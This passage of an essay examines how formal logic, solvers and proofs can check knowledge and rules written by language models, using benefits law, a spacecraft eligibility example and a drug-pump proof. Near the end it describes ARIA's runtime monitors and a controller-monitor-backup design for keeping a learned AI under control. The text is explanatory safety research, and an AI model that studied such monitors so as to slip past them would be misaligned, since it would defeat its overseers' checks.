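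These error rates are low, but the topics were easy, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about Plato and the French Revolution. Some of the relations are also so vague that they are hard to get wrong, such as one stating only that two concepts are related. The check did not count omissions, which made up most of the problems in several reviews of medical ontologies. The method also depends on experts to correct the files, but no experiment tested how well they do it.

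Generating facts with a language model is cheap. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that GPT-4.1 could produce about 750,000 facts in 30 hours for $325. At the prices and reply lengths they give, the cost would be closer to $1,500, which is still low. But if 0.8 percent of the facts were wrong, as in the Claude sample, the file would contain 6,000 errors. At one minute per fact, a person would need more than six working years to read it all.

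### Benefits rules that a solver can check

Public benefits are a harder test, because the rules have conditions and exceptions. In 2024 a team tried several language models on food stamp and Medicaid policies from seven American states. They concluded in a report on the Digital Government Hub that the models could help turn policy into code, but complex logic still required outside knowledge and repeated human correction. Models improved quickly after that. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 did best on tax cases when it translated both the relevant law and the facts into logic, without worked examples. The paper suggests that people could eventually encode whole legal systems with this kind of help.

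Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, applied the idea to the letters in which California's counties explain food stamp decisions. OpenAI's o1 translated each provision of the state's rules into logic, stored with a citation, and also translated the reason given in each letter. A solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of statements true together, then checked whether the law, the facts, the reason and the decision were compatible.

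In one case, San Diego County moved to stop a man's food stamps in 2020 because his income was too high for a household of one. The rule amounts to this:

> IF gross income is above the limit for the household's size,
> THEN the applicant is not eligible.

The man received $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41, which was above the limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction in the decision that he was ineligible. When the researchers changed only the decision, to "eligible", the solver reported a contradiction and identified the provision responsible.

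They did the same with 50 cases from the state's hearings, ten in each of five areas of the law. Each case appeared once with the real decision and once with the opposite one. The reported accuracy was 97.7 percent, and the only errors concerned students. The solver was less accurate at identifying the provision at fault. Its F1 score, which falls when the solver omits the right provision or adds wrong ones, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If the solver always included the right provision, a score of 0.51 would mean it listed about three provisions.

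However, reversing a decision creates an obvious contradiction, and each case depended on a single provision, so the test does not show how well the method would catch subtle mistakes or handle cases in which several rules interact. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also stress that a pass means only that the explanation is compatible with the encoded law. The decision may still be wrong, and some legal standards require discretion that logic cannot capture.

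The San Diego case also shows that a readable rule can omit important conditions. According to the hearing decision, a household of one faced an ordinary limit of $1,354, and the $2,082 limit belonged to a special category. Households with an elderly or disabled member were exempt from the ordinary test. The rule has one limit for each household size and no exemption. The omissions made no difference to the man in San Diego, who was over both limits and not exempt. But if a 70-year-old on the same income received the same letter, the solver would not flag it based on this rule alone. Someone reading the rule might not object either, unless they knew about the exemption.

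### Running a wrong rule correctly

The distinction between writing a rule correctly and running it correctly is central to *Confidently Wrong*, by Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026). The three work for Aethis, whose product has language models write eligibility rules and a solver apply them. One of their tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. An applicant normally needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt in any case.

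In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 cases about this law wrong. The researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, and it was wrong all 70 times. By April most of the errors had disappeared, although the model's name was the same. A fixed set of rules would have given the same answers in both months. For an agency that has to justify its decisions, that stability may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

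The solver got all 225 of the team's cases right, but it was running reference rules, so this result is weak evidence of how well AI writes rules. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal questions, where the company's system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models.

None of this protects against a misreading when a model writes the rules. Let A mean that the applicant has 500 hours and a licence, B that they are 60 or over, C that the mission is orbital, and D that they have 1,000 hours. The applicant qualifies if

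A or (B and not C) or D.

Several of the models wrongly treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age. A model that made the same mistake while writing the rule might produce

A or (B and (not C or D)).

Under this version, a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence fails every time. The formula is well formed and contradicts nothing, and the solver applies it correctly. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only that the rules are executed correctly. To check the rules themselves, they rely mainly on test cases written by experts, with optional manual review. The MYCIN group likewise concluded that the best way to test a knowledge base was to run it on cases.

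### What a proof about the world covers

A more ambitious proposal would extend these checks to AI systems that act in the world. In 2024 a group of researchers gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

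Suppose an AI system controls a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's blood. Let C be the concentration in milligrams per litre, u the pump's rate in milligrams per hour, V the volume the drug spreads through and k the rate at which the body removes it. A simple world model is

rate of change of C = u/V − kC.

The specification is that C, which starts at zero, must never exceed 10. Suppose V is 40 litres, k is 0.1 per hour, and the software cannot set the pump above 40 milligrams per hour. When C reaches 10, the body removes 0.1 × 10 = 1 milligram per litre each hour, while the pump adds at most 40/40 = 1 milligram per litre, so C cannot rise further. This proof covers every possible pattern of pumping up to the maximum, which no number of tests could do.

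If the pump is connected to a patient with poor kidney function, whose body removes the drug at half the rate, the concentration at full speed climbs towards 20, twice the limit. The proof contains no mistake, but its world model does not describe this patient. The specification could also be wrong, if 10 is already a dangerous level, or incomplete. It sets no minimum dose, so a pump that never runs would satisfy it.

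Verification can therefore be complete when most of the validation remains to be done. Someone still has to check whether the equation describes real patients, whether the limit is right, and whether the bedside pump runs the software the proof covers.

AI could make such proofs much easier to produce. Finding a proof is often hard, but a small program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme that funds tools for this. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that as proofs multiply, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will need to examine these with particular care, and the programme is paying for tools that show them edge cases and hidden assumptions.

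The programme has also narrowed its immediate aims. It originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training models to building tools, and is starting its applications with cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) explained that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and that power grids and water systems need secure software as more people become able to carry out sophisticated attacks. The formally verified operating system core seL4 is a good precedent. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

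### Shared mistakes, long files and changing facts

A false statement in a hand-built rule base could pass every check if the other statements were consistent with it. This may happen more often when AI writes the statements. If one AI model writes the pump's world model, control software and test cases, the same wrong assumption about kidneys may appear in all three. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's method has a similar weakness, since o1 translates both the law and the letter. If it mistranslates a phrase the same way in both, the solver will find the two consistent. A contradictory formal model is even more dangerous, because in ordinary logic any claim follows from a contradiction, including the claim that the system is safe. Verifiers should therefore first check that the assumptions can all be true together.

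Developers can have two different models encode the same law separately, then use a solver to search for a case on which the two versions differ. For the two spacecraft formulas, it would find an applicant under 60 with at least 1,000 hours and no licence. A person would then have to look up only that case, instead of comparing the formulas line by line. This improves on writing test cases by hand because the solver can find situations that the authors overlooked. But it won't reveal an error that both models make in the same way.

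AI can also help with reading. Suppose an AI reviewer goes through the 750,000 facts, catches 80 percent of the 6,000 errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the correct facts. A human expert would then have about 12,240 flags to judge, of which 4,800 would be real errors. At one minute each, judging the flags would take five weeks, while reading every fact would take six years. About 1,200 errors would remain, and they would tend to be those that looked plausible to both the author and the reviewer.

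The old finding that review does not scale needs some revision. People could never read a file as large as Cyc's, but AI can read all of it as often as its owner likes. Evidence that does not come from the same texts, such as patient measurements, court rulings and user complaints, is still scarce.

Upkeep will probably also take less work but still be necessary. California's $1,354 limit applied only from October 2019 to September 2020. Because each rule has a citation, a program could list the rules affected by a change in the law, and a model could draft new versions overnight. Someone would still have to update the test cases and decide whether the new answers were right. If a world model changes, the proofs that depend on it need checking again.

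Physical systems can also change without warning. A patient's kidneys may start to fail only hours after the proof about the pump is finished. Ammann's programme includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. These can detect a model that has been wrong from the first day, which the control charts for hospital alerts could not do because they compared an alert only with its own past. If the model predicts a concentration of 8 and the blood test shows 14, the model is wrong about something. The monitors only work for quantities that someone measures. Ammann lists the maintenance of the programme's own tools among its open questions.

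Supporters can reply that the method doesn't need to work everywhere. Verified software for a bank or a power station would be valuable even if nobody ever wrote a formal model of a hospital. This is a strong reply, but a narrow subject is not enough. XCON's subject was narrow, but its rules changed constantly. The core of an operating system suits proof better because people designed it, its specification changes slowly, and its designers can state exactly what it should do. Benefits law has published rules but changes often. In epidemiology and economics, where experts dispute the causes, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, which is all the checkers of the 1980s could test.

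### Knowledge that resists being written down

Cheng objects that the most valuable knowledge cannot be written as rules at all, and argues this from both the history of expert systems and the structure of skill. The history shows only what people managed to write.

Cheng starts from Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who carves an ox with perfect ease. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness and wear of the blade, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle, the force he applies and the individual ox. Cheng thinks no number of rules could capture this skill, because the variables are continuous and the best value of each depends on the others, while rules divide the world into separate cases.

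However, rules can approximate continuous quantities if there are enough of them. Dividing each of the seven variables into ten ranges gives 10⁷ combinations, and dividing each into a hundred gives 10¹⁴. This supports Cheng's view that nobody could write the butcher's skill as a table of if-then rules, but it means the obstacle is the number of rules after all. Variables that depend on each other can also have a short description. For example, each planet's motion depends on the position of every other planet, yet Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line.

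A language model is a counterexample to the literal claim. Its numbers and the arithmetic that combines them fit in a computer file, so its knowledge is written down in a form that a machine can follow exactly. But people cannot read that file as a set of claims. Cheng's argument is more convincing as the claim that some skills may have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to judge.

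*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit. It lists turning part of what a model has learned into verified code as one approach to guaranteed safety. It notes that a physicist could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the exact method they use to recognise their own mother. The rocket code alone could still be very useful.

Checking a skill can also require much less knowledge than having it. We can require Cook Ding to keep the knife away from his other hand without explaining how he carves. Cheng recommends limiting what AI systems can do instead of trusting their training, and such limits are explicit rules. Ammann describes one design that has a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup controller, with a proof about how the three behave together. The main controller could be a learned model that nobody understands,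 as long as the monitor detects trouble early enough for the backup to take over.

This works when people can state the danger without describing the skill, as with the pump's limit of 10. It is much harder for a model that summarises patients' records. A hospital can require every recorded allergy to appear in the summary, and a program can check that. But judging whether a summary includes everything that matters to the patient takes the same judgement as writing it, and no one knows how to turn that requirement into a specification a verifier could use.
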